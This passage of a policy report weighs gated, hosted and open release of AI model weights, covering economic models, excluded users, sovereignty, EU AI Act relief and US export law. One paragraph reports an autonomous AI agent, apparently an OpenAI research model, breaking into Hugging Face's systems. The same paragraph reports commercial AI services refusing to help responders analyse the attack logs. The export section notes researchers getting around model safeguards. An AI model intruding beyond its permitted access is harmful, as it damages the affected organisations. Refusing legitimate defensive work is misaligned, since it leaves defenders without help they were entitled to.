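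An American developer has little influence over foreign open-weight substitutes for its models. The Atlantic Council notes that the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025. If an American company gates a comparable model, a criminal can still download a Chinese one the same day, while a hospital that wants the American model has to apply and wait.

The objection is weaker when the substitute matches only some of the gated model's abilities. A model that finds flaws as well as Mythos may still be worse at breaking into a network without human help. A developer therefore has to compare models on the task it is worried about.

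A simple formula shows how large the capability gap must be, and how long it must last, for exclusion to help. Let *h* be the harm that exclusion prevents each month, beyond what misusers could do with the best free model. Let *v* be the monthly loss to honest outsiders and *F* the cost of running the gate. Suppose someone publishes an equivalent model after *T* months, and misusers first get either that model or a leaked copy after *D* months. Exclusion does more good than harm if:

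*hD* > *vT* + *F*

Suppose *h* is $3 million, *v* is $1 million and *F* is $6 million. If the weights never leak, *D* equals *T*, and the gap must last more than three months for the gate to do more good than harm. If an equivalent model takes a year to appear, the weights must stay secret for more than six months, because honest outsiders go without the model for the whole year. With these figures, a gate that failed after a week, as LLaMA's did, would do more harm than good.

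A larger capability gap doesn't always strengthen the case for a gate, because it raises both the monthly harm misusers could do (*h*) and the monthly loss to honest outsiders (*v*). If *v* is greater than *h*, no gap lasts long enough to justify a gate. In practice, the gap tends to narrow gradually. If *h* and *v* both fell steadily to zero, a gate that never leaked would be justified only if the gap lasted more than six months, twice as long as if they stayed constant.

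### Who gets a substitute first?

The formula treats misusers as one group, but a government can find a substitute more easily than an amateur can. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models three groups separately:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or train a copy on a hosted model's answers.
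- Opportunistic adversaries mostly misuse a model only if it is easy to get.
- Defenders include the many organisations and volunteers who maintain software.

The model assumes that a laboratory has already built a dangerous but useful system and will keep to whatever release policy it announces. If the laboratory withholds the weights, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. Each group's monthly chance of finding one is constant and independent of the other's. Commey uses illustrative yearly rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries (*λ*S) and 0.70 for defenders (*λ*D), which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years.

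The main equation scores each release policy, *r*, by its benefits minus its harms:

*W*(*r*) = ∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*

The integral adds up benefits, *b*, and harms, *H*, from now into the indefinite future. Benefits include privacy, competition and local control. Harm rises as adversaries become more capable and falls as defenders do. It also includes a separate amount for opportunistic misuse. The discount rate, *ρ*, makes later years count for less. *I* is a one-off cost, mainly for the risk created because published weights can't be recalled.

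Under these assumptions, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when *λ*S is greater than *λ*D. For either group, the expected time with a substitute, after discounting, is:

*λ*/(*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*))

With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, this is about 2.09 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding therefore delays the defenders more.

Commey works out who would gain from an open release by asking how likely each group is to have a substitute anyway by a given date. After *t* years, release adds *q* × *e*^(−*λt*) to a group's expected capability, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. The table shows the results after one year, assuming the model is equally useful to every group.

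| Group | Has a substitute if the laboratory withholds | Extra chance of access from open release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic adversaries | Close to 0% | Close to 100 points |

Release helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it helps opportunistic adversaries most. People who agreed on every number in the table could therefore still disagree about release. Those who worry mainly about foreign governments could favour it, while those who worry about amateurs could favour a gate.

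Different numbers can reverse the result for defenders. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than sophisticated adversaries, at rates of 1.5 and 0.2. Release adds 82 points for the adversaries and 22 for the defenders. If a model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, release can also add more to attackers' capability even when they would have found a substitute sooner.

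If nothing else changes, the faster sophisticated adversaries can find substitutes for withheld weights, the stronger the case for release, because withholding achieves less against them. In a simplified version of the model, release can become better than control once substitution passes a certain rate. There isn't always such a threshold, because severe opportunistic misuse can make control better whatever the substitution rate, and large benefits from open access can do the same for release.

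### A head start for selected defenders

One of Commey's policies gives selected defenders early access and then publishes the weights. The early period helps only if a defender puts protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. For a period of *τ* years, the chance of this is:

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*S) × (1 − *e*^(−(*μ* + *λ*S)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the rate at which selected defenders finish their work. Commey's main value is 2.5 a year, so they take about five months on average. With one year of early access, the chance of success is about 70%. If defenders took two years on average and adversaries found a substitute in three months, the chance would be 11%, and a longer early-access period would barely improve it.

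Commey leaves out leaks by the selected recipients, which matter a great deal for gated weights. In the earlier example, 100 recipients each have a 1% yearly chance of leaking. If adversaries could use a leaked copy immediately, leaks would raise their rate of getting access from 0.95 to about 1.96 a year and cut the chance of a successful head start from 70% to 55%. Admitting fewer defenders would reduce the risk of leaks but leave more software unprotected.

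The paper compares early access with three other policies. The table gives each policy's score under the illustrative values and the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which it scores best. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Score | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
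| Controlled access, hosted or gated | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access comes first in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. It comes first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range assumed for the amount of opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest quarter.

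The score for controlled access probably makes gated release look better than it is. Commey puts hosted and gated access in one category, assumes little misuse for both and, in the main example, applies no penalty for being unable to recall the model. These assumptions fit a hosted model better than gated weights, which the developer cannot monitor or recall.

### What researchers have measured

Commey's calculations use only illustrative values. The closest real measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The institute's earlier tests, from January to September 2025, had found a lag of six to ten months. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, uses the July estimate to argue that the US government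 should pay more attention to open models.

An attacker or defender can take more or less time than that lag to get a substitute. A government might steal a new model within weeks, and a small charity might need a year to install one that is already free. The estimate also covers only cyber capabilities, so it is no guide to how long a gate on a biology model would be useful.

The institute also compared the cost of one long simulated cyberattack. Commey reports that, at advertised prices, it cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker whom Anthropic refused might therefore pay less elsewhere, although these prices exclude staff, equipment and access to a target.

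Commey lists several quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long each group takes to find a substitute, how soon defenders turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from people who would act only if the weights were public. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found with AI and passes them to defenders. Its records could eventually help measure the second of these, but the launch announcement included no repair times.

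### Why a developer may choose badly

A developer's best choice for itself may not be the best for society. Commey describes the developer's goal as profit minus the share of the harm that it bears:

*U* = *π* − *χJ*

Here *π* is profit, *J* is total harm and *χ* is the developer's share of that harm. Suppose a developer bears 10%. If gating a model would earn it an extra $5 million but leave defenders unable to prevent $20 million of harm, the developer would count only $2 million of that harm and gate the model. The model would then be too closed, because the total harm exceeds the extra profit.

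The same developer can also be too open. Suppose publishing the weights would earn it $5 million by attracting users from a rival, but cause $20 million of extra harm through misuse. It would again count only $2 million of that harm, so it would publish. In both cases, it would make the better choice if it bore more than a quarter of the harm.

Making developers pay for misuse could discourage them from giving access too freely, but it would probably do little to stop them from restricting access too much. The victim of a cyberattack may be able to sue the company whose model the attacker used, but would find it much harder to sue a company for refusing a model to people who might have prevented the attack.

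### Honest people who are left out

Any screening refuses some honest applicants by mistake, but some rules exclude whole groups of them. Requiring an academic affiliation excludes independent researchers, and barring commercial use excludes small firms. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Release* that choosing users by their field of expertise can miss unforeseen contributions. For example, a developer that admits only security specialists would not learn what a nurse or a translator might have noticed.

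Rules based on location exclude people for something they may be unable to change. Solaiman and colleagues write that regional restrictions can prevent some misuse, but can also stop populations from benefiting and leave them with fewer technical skills. A doctor in an embargoed country loses access to the model whatever the government there does, and that government may still be able to get the weights through a front company elsewhere.

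Price can also exclude people. Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, that closed models generally require a credit card from a trusted bank and so exclude billions of people. Many services have a free version, so this applies mainly to heavier use. A gated release would have the same problem only if it charged a fee.

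A developer could also deny its critics access. Commey mentions discriminatory denial and censorship among the risks that the club-good model does not treat separately. An applicant who suspected this would struggle to prove it, because developers don't have to explain a refusal. An independent appeals panel could help if it could see the developer's records.

Published application figures show little about who loses out. Meta's figures for OPT-175B, for example, don't compare success rates by country. More detailed application figures would still miss people who never applied because they expected to be rejected. A survey of researchers who wanted a gated model could count these people too.

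### Approved users who can't run the model

Approval is of limited use to someone without suitable computers. Solaiman and colleagues estimated the cost of the chips needed to run two large open-weight models locally in early 2025. Servers, electricity and maintenance would cost extra.

| Model | Chips needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, with less precise weights | 8 Nvidia H100s | $200,000 |
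| Llama 3.1 405B, at full precision with its longest input | 12 Nvidia H100s | $300,000 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 8 Nvidia H200s | $256,000 |

Newer models can need much more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which would cost between $1.6 million and $2 million at the prices in the study.

Renting is cheaper for occasional use. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of Llama 3.1 405B on a hosted service at $16 per million output tokens, so the $200,000 for eight chips would buy 12.5 billion, far more than most small research projects need. But a hospital that applied for the weights to keep its records on its own premises would have to send those records elsewhere to use such a service.

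Users also need the skill to install and adapt a model, and the model must work in their language. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.1 lists eight languages, including Hindi and Thai but not Swahili. A Kenyan health charity might pass Meta's checks, find enough computing power and still get poor answers in Swahili.

These barriers also hold back some misusers. Solaiman and colleagues note that amateurs need technical skill to carry out sophisticated attacks, although simple interfaces and free tools reduce this protection. If few outsiders could run a model anyway, excluding them would do less good and less harm. Gating a model that runs on a laptop affects many more people than gating one that needs 64 specialised chips.

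### What AI companies disagree about

Most large AI companies publicly oppose a ban on open weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, argues that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. The signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter concedes that developers lose control of published weights, but says that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

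Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In his statement, Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, denied that the company had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control. But he disputed that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

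Both sides may be right, but about different risks. A software company that learns of a flaw can publish a repair quickly, so wide access may help defenders in software security. Vaccines take much longer, which supports Amodei's concern about biology. The letter also draws a parallel with open-source software, whose users can find and fix flaws together. The parallel is imperfect because people who misuse a model can keep the old weights.

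Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, so that their risks are judged on evidence. He also supports stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. Testing would replace some guesswork, but testing only the model isn't enough to decide whether to gate it. Commey points out that two equally capable models may call for different release policies if only one has a close substitute.

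Both positions suit the business models of the companies that hold them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, say stricter scrutiny of open models could protect the largest firms from competition. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* objects that a warning about the wrong state having powerful AI "is not a safety argument". These interests justify examining the evidence closely, but they do not show that either side is wrong.

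The letter is about what governments should restrict, so a company can support it and still gate its own models. Google signed it and continues to vet applicants for AlphaFold 3.

### Countries that rely on foreign models

Governments worry about being denied access to models that others control. Just Security argues that most governments will never be able to build a leading model from scratch, and many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive closed ones. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their approach, 19 build on existing open weights, 17 start from scratch and four do both, so more than half rely at least partly on weights that somebody else chose to publish.

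Many countries are preparing for the possibility that the United States will restrict access or use their dependence as leverage, according to a February 2026 article by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Chinese open-weight models have offered an alternative. President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* interprets China's support for it partly as a hedge against American restrictions on computing.

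That alternative may become less dependable. In October, China proposed export controls that would cover some AI models deployed abroad. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open weights. The draft would exempt API access and technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A country that had built a national model on Chinese weights could keep using them, but might get only hosted access to the next version.

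Open weights can also create dependence. Lawfare compares them to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter telecom markets in poorer countries. The first product costs almost nothing, but the buyer may come to need the supplier's other technology. American companies have similar ambitions. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* presents its open models as a way to build the world's AI infrastructure "on US-led rails".

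Gated weights give a government more secure access than a hosted model does, because a foreign company can't switch off a copy in the government's own data centre. Access is less secure than with open weights, because the government must apply again for each new version and the licence may require it to delete the old one. A country that wants to stay independent could ask for a licence that never expires and train its own engineers to maintain the model.

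### Privacy for dissidents and journalists

In the Journal of Democracy, Gladstein makes a different case for open weights, describing an activist who uses AI to plan a protest overnight. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, and a government may later demand them or a spy may steal them. Running a model on her own laptop keeps her requests there.

Once she had gated weights, they would protect her requests equally well, but applying for them would be a problem. A form that asks for her name, employer and country creates a record that she wanted the model, and an activist working in secret may have no organisation to name. A human rights group or other intermediary she trusts could apply and share a copy, but only if the licence allowed it.

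Gladstein acknowledges that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the assistants that activists need. Open weights also help the governments that activists oppose, since a security service can download the same files and has more computers to run them on. But a security service could probably get a gated model through theft or a front organisation, while an activist probably could not. In Commey's model, withholding weights under these conditions delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries.

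### Outside scrutiny: gated weights or hosted access?

Researchers can check some of a developer's claims without the model's weights. For example, hosted access is enough to measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Solaiman and colleagues note that other research, such as interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), often requires weights. The table compares the two arrangements.

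| Task or concern | Gated weights | Hosted research access |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the model's answers | Possible, with enough computing power | Possible, at little cost |
| Studying how the model works internally | Possible | Only if the developer provides special access |
| Testing whether fine-tuning removes safeguards | Possible | Only if the service allows fine-tuning |
| Testing the filters on the public product | Not possible, because filters do not come with the weights | Possible |
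| Repeating a test a year later | Possible with the same copy | Uncertain, because the developer may change or withdraw the model |
| Keeping the research private from the developer | Possible | Difficult, because the developer can log requests |
| Preventing leaks of the weights | Depends on every recipient | Depends only on the developer and its contractors |

Hosted access gives the developer more power over a critical researcher than gated weights do. The developer can see what the researcher is testing, correct embarrassing answers before the researcher publishes them, or close the account. A researcher with gated weights can finish the work even if the developer objects, although the developer can still refuse the researcher's next application.

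Another weakness of hosted access is that a provider's safeguards can block defensive work. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, and the response team tried to use commercial AI services to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Commey reports that the services refused requests containing real attack commands because their safeguards treated the material as offensive hacking. The team completed the work with GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence private. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause of the intrusion.

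The incident supports giving defenders a model they can run themselves, but it does not show that everyone needs the weights. Commey suggests that organisations responsible for critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model ready on their own systems, whether or not its weights are public. This would work even if the provider were offline or unwilling to help. Alternatively, a hosted service could have an emergency mode that relaxes its safeguards for identified responders and records what they do. This would avoid distributing more copies of the model.

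If a model is dangerous enough to justify restricting its weights, hosted access can serve most outside testers at less risk. The developer could reserve the weights for the few studies that need them, and let researchers do some of that work in a controlled environment like the one Özcan and colleagues propose. But if the developer runs that environment and chooses who may use it, outside scrutiny still depends on the developer's goodwill. An independent body could instead choose the researchers and protect their right to publish.

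## How do public laws treat gated weights?

Gating a model's weights can increase its developer's legal duties. The European Union lifts some duties only for models that anyone may download, use and pass on. American export rules do not cover published weights but can cover the same weights when a developer shares them privately.

### The European Union's relief for open models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider, usually the developer, must:

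- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to meet the first two duties or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets people freely use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The guidelines explain which licence terms qualify.

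| Term | Effect on the relief |
|---|---|
| Users must credit the developer or keep the same terms on copies | None |
| The developer verifies users for safety, without unfair discrimination | None |
| Users may not use the model in ways that seriously threaten safety or rights | None, if the limit is proportionate |
| Only research or non-commercial use | Lost |
| No redistribution | Lost |
| Limits that start when a user reaches a certain size | Lost |
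| A separate commercial licence for some uses | Lost |
| Payment for the model | Lost |

A registration form alone therefore doesn't forfeit the relief. A click-through release could qualify if anyone could get access and the licence let them share the files. A vetted release would have difficulty qualifying, because weights that a developer may refuse to provide are hard to describe as public.

AlphaFold 3 falls outside these duties because it predicts molecular structures and is not a general-purpose model. If Google released a language model on the same terms, two restrictions would each disqualify it from the relief: recipients may use AlphaFold 3 only for non-commercial work, and they can't share it outside their organisation.

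Kimi K3 is easier to download but also fails the test. Moonshot requires large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement, which is both a size limit and a separate commercial licence. Moonshot would therefore lose the relief for every user, including a student who will never come near the revenue threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses the plain MIT licence, which has no such term.

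The Act gives no open-source relief to models with "systemic risk", so for the most powerful models the licence doesn't change the provider's duties. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must meet all the ordinary duties and also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If K3's training exceeded that threshold, Moonshot would gain no relief by switching to the MIT licence.

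The security duty could make a gate harder to run. The Act's preamble lists accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers that providers should consider. It is unclear whether this covers copies held by approved recipients, but a developer that gave weights to hundreds of organisations without asking how they would store them might have trouble defending its precautions.

### When a developer shuts Europe out

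Some developers exclude Europeans altogether, as MiniMax does with its video model H3. According to the guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out use on the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. It would then have to meet the provider's duties, such as summarising the training data, though it has never seen that data and may know little about how the developer trained the model.

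A recipient can also become a provider by changing the model. The guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act dealt mainly with high-risk AI systems and did not alter the open-source relief. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

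### How a legal line between open and closed changes developers' choices

A developer that would lose the relief can loosen its licence or accept the extra duties. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as a game between a developer and a specialist company that fine-tunes the developer's model.

A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open-source (*θ*) and what falling short will cost the developer (*p*). The two companies then bargain over revenue. The developer chooses an openness level, *ω*, between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open), and the specialist decides how much to improve the model. The developer's payoff is:

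[*εω* + *δ*(1 − *ω*)]*α*₁ − *α*₀*ω* − *cα*₁(1 − *ω*) − *p*

Here *α*₀ is the model's performance before fine-tuning and *α*₁ is its performance afterwards, which also equals the revenue the model earns. The developer's bargained share is *δ*. Openness reduces what the developer can collect from that share but brings a reputational reward, *ε*. The next two terms are the costs of opening and running the model. The developer pays *p* only if *ω* is below *θ*.

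The specialist's best choice is to raise performance to:

*α*₁ = *α*₀ + *ω*(1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*)/2

If the model is fully closed, *ω* is 0 and the specialist improves nothing. More openness makes fine-tuning cheaper, but the specialist pays more of the running costs.

The table compares a weak model with one that performs ten times as well. The payoffs without regulation come from Qiu and colleagues. The other payoffs are calculated from their formulas with a threshold of 0.5, assuming that the developer has bargained for a 90% share.

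| | Weak model (*α*₀ = 0.1) | Strong model (*α*₀ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty needed to make the developer comply | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Developer's payoff without regulation | 0.047 | 0.492 |
| Developer's payoff if it complies | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Specialist's payoff without regulation | 0.049 | 0.491 |
| Specialist's payoff if the developer complies | 0.092 | 0.582 |

With the weak model, a small penalty leaves both companies better off. Without the penalty, a developer promised 90% would keep the model closed and earn 0.089, leaving the specialist only 0.01, so the specialist would not agree to that share. The penalty makes opening the model worthwhile for the developer, and the specialist then improves it enough to make up for the developer's larger share.

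With the strong model, the developer would lose most of its payoff by complying. It already earns a lot from the closed version, so it will pay any penalty below 0.83 and stay closed. Qiu and colleagues call this a deadweight loss, because the penalty lowers payoffs without making the model more open. If the penalty and the threshold are both too high, the developer withdraws the model.

The EU's rules give developers the weakest incentive to release weights openly in these cases. For an ordinary model, a restrictive licence means the developer must do some paperwork and appoint a representative, which a company hoping for 30% of cloud firms' revenue would probably accept. For a model with systemic risk, the duties are the same whatever the licence, so the rules give the developer no reason to choose an open one.

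The game leaves out much of what matters for gated release. It generally treats greater openness and performance as good, though Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that a regulator must also consider safety. It includes only one developer, so it doesn't cover developers who open a model to undercut a rival. It also reduces openness to a single number.

### Published and unpublished weights in American export law

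The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with possible military uses. Its rules do not cover "published" technology. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that this means technology available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion to the constitutional value of free access to information.

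Sharing weights with an approved foreign recipient can be an export, even though posting the same file for everyone is not. The developer's own gated licence bans redistribution, which keeps the weights from counting as published.

| Arrangement | Likely position under the export rules |
|---|---|
| Public download that anyone may share | Published, so outside the rules |
| Conditional licence that lets everyone share the files | Probably published, because the limits apply to use |
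| Click-through gate | Depends on whether it admits everyone and lets them share |
| Vetted release with a ban on sharing | Unpublished, so sending the weights abroad is an export |
| Hosted access | Disputed, because the weights stay on the server |

This result has a practical defence, though it looks backwards because a public post reaches every country at once. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that nobody can contain weights once they are public, whereas a government can still stop a private transfer. The exclusion does not cover certain computer files for making guns, even when someone posts them online, so the government could try to write a similar exception for weights.

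An export can also take place inside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's latest country of citizenship or permanent residence. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. A university that received controlled weights and shared them with a visiting foreign researcher could therefore need its own export licence, even if the developer's terms allowed sharing within the university.

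Lawyers could dispute this by comparing weights to object code, as in the copyright debate, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Even if the comparison succeeded, sending weights abroad would still be an ordinary export.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced the first controls aimed specifically at weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes a licence requirement for closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That threshold was about twice the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. BIS would have reviewed every application with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and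 Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

The rule had large exceptions. It did not apply to open weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best open ones, so each stronger open release could have freed some closed models from control. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could also receive weights without a licence, except in countries under an arms embargo. For this exception, the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required the weights to be stored in a facility that met set security guidelines. The text also extended the controls to models trained abroad on American chips, including fine-tuned and quantized versions.

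If an American developer had approved a British company, a Brazilian university and a Chinese university for a vetted release of such a model, the British company could have received the weights if its storage was secure enough. The developer would have needed a licence to send them to either university and should have expected a refusal. It could have avoided these restrictions by publishing the weights, but then everyone would have had access to them, including the Chinese university.

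The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the special export category for model weights.

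As of December 2026, sending gated weights abroad therefore usually needs no licence. One is still required for embargoed countries, blacklisted recipients and some military uses, so a developer has reason to ask where applicants live and whom they work for. New controls can also take effect without warning, as Anthropic found in June.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that the department acted after a company warned officials that researchers had got around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice,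 so it switched both models off for everyone.

Two weeks later, Commerce exempted certain "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic reopened it to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the end of the controls on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards by then, but *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the order was also hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

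The order's legal basis was weak because the models were hosted. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce could cite the risk of distillation, but Harvard Law Review notes that BIS does not treat merely potential access to technology as a release.

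Those objections would be much weaker against an order about gated weights, because the recipient gets the technology itself. The developer could also comply with such an order more easily for new applicants if its form asked about citizenship and residence status. But the order would come too late for copies already abroad.

### Where controls can still work

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Lawfare, September 2026), Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if they apply at the right chokepoints. One candidate is the computing power needed to train and run models. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. A gate is another chokepoint, because a developer or government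 can refuse a transfer before the recipient has a copy.

China may adopt a similar distinction. Its draft export controls exempt public technology, so an approved foreign recipient of gated Chinese weights might need Beijing's permission, while someone downloading public weights would not. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing could later cut off the flow of models. The government already has other ways to stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the government has not settled how to balance openness against security.

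### Could the US government require a gate?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech only from the government, so it does not stop Google from refusing an applicant. It could matter if Congress banned developers from publishing certain weights or required them to get a licence first. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, another Lawfare analysis, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless.

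The closest precedents concern encryption. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers also share weights to communicate their results and let others check them. But weights are billions of numbers, and almost nobody can learn an idea by reading them the way a programmer can by reading source code. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines this distinction between expression and function. If a court saw weights as mainly functional, the government would have much more freedom to restrict them.

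If weights are speech, a duty to get permission before sharing them is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with particular suspicion. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the licensing board to decide quickly and to go to court itself to justify a ban. A licensing system for weights could follow that model, with a short deadline for each decision and a prompt hearing before a judge. Including these safeguards from the start makes practical sense because they would burden the government little, even if courts later decided that weights were not speech.

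Such safeguards would be most useful when officials choose who gets a model. An applicant whom Google rejects has no First Amendment claim against Google. But if Commerce drew up a list of trusted recipients and left out a laboratory that had criticised the government, the laboratory might have a claim against Commerce, whether or not the weights were speech.
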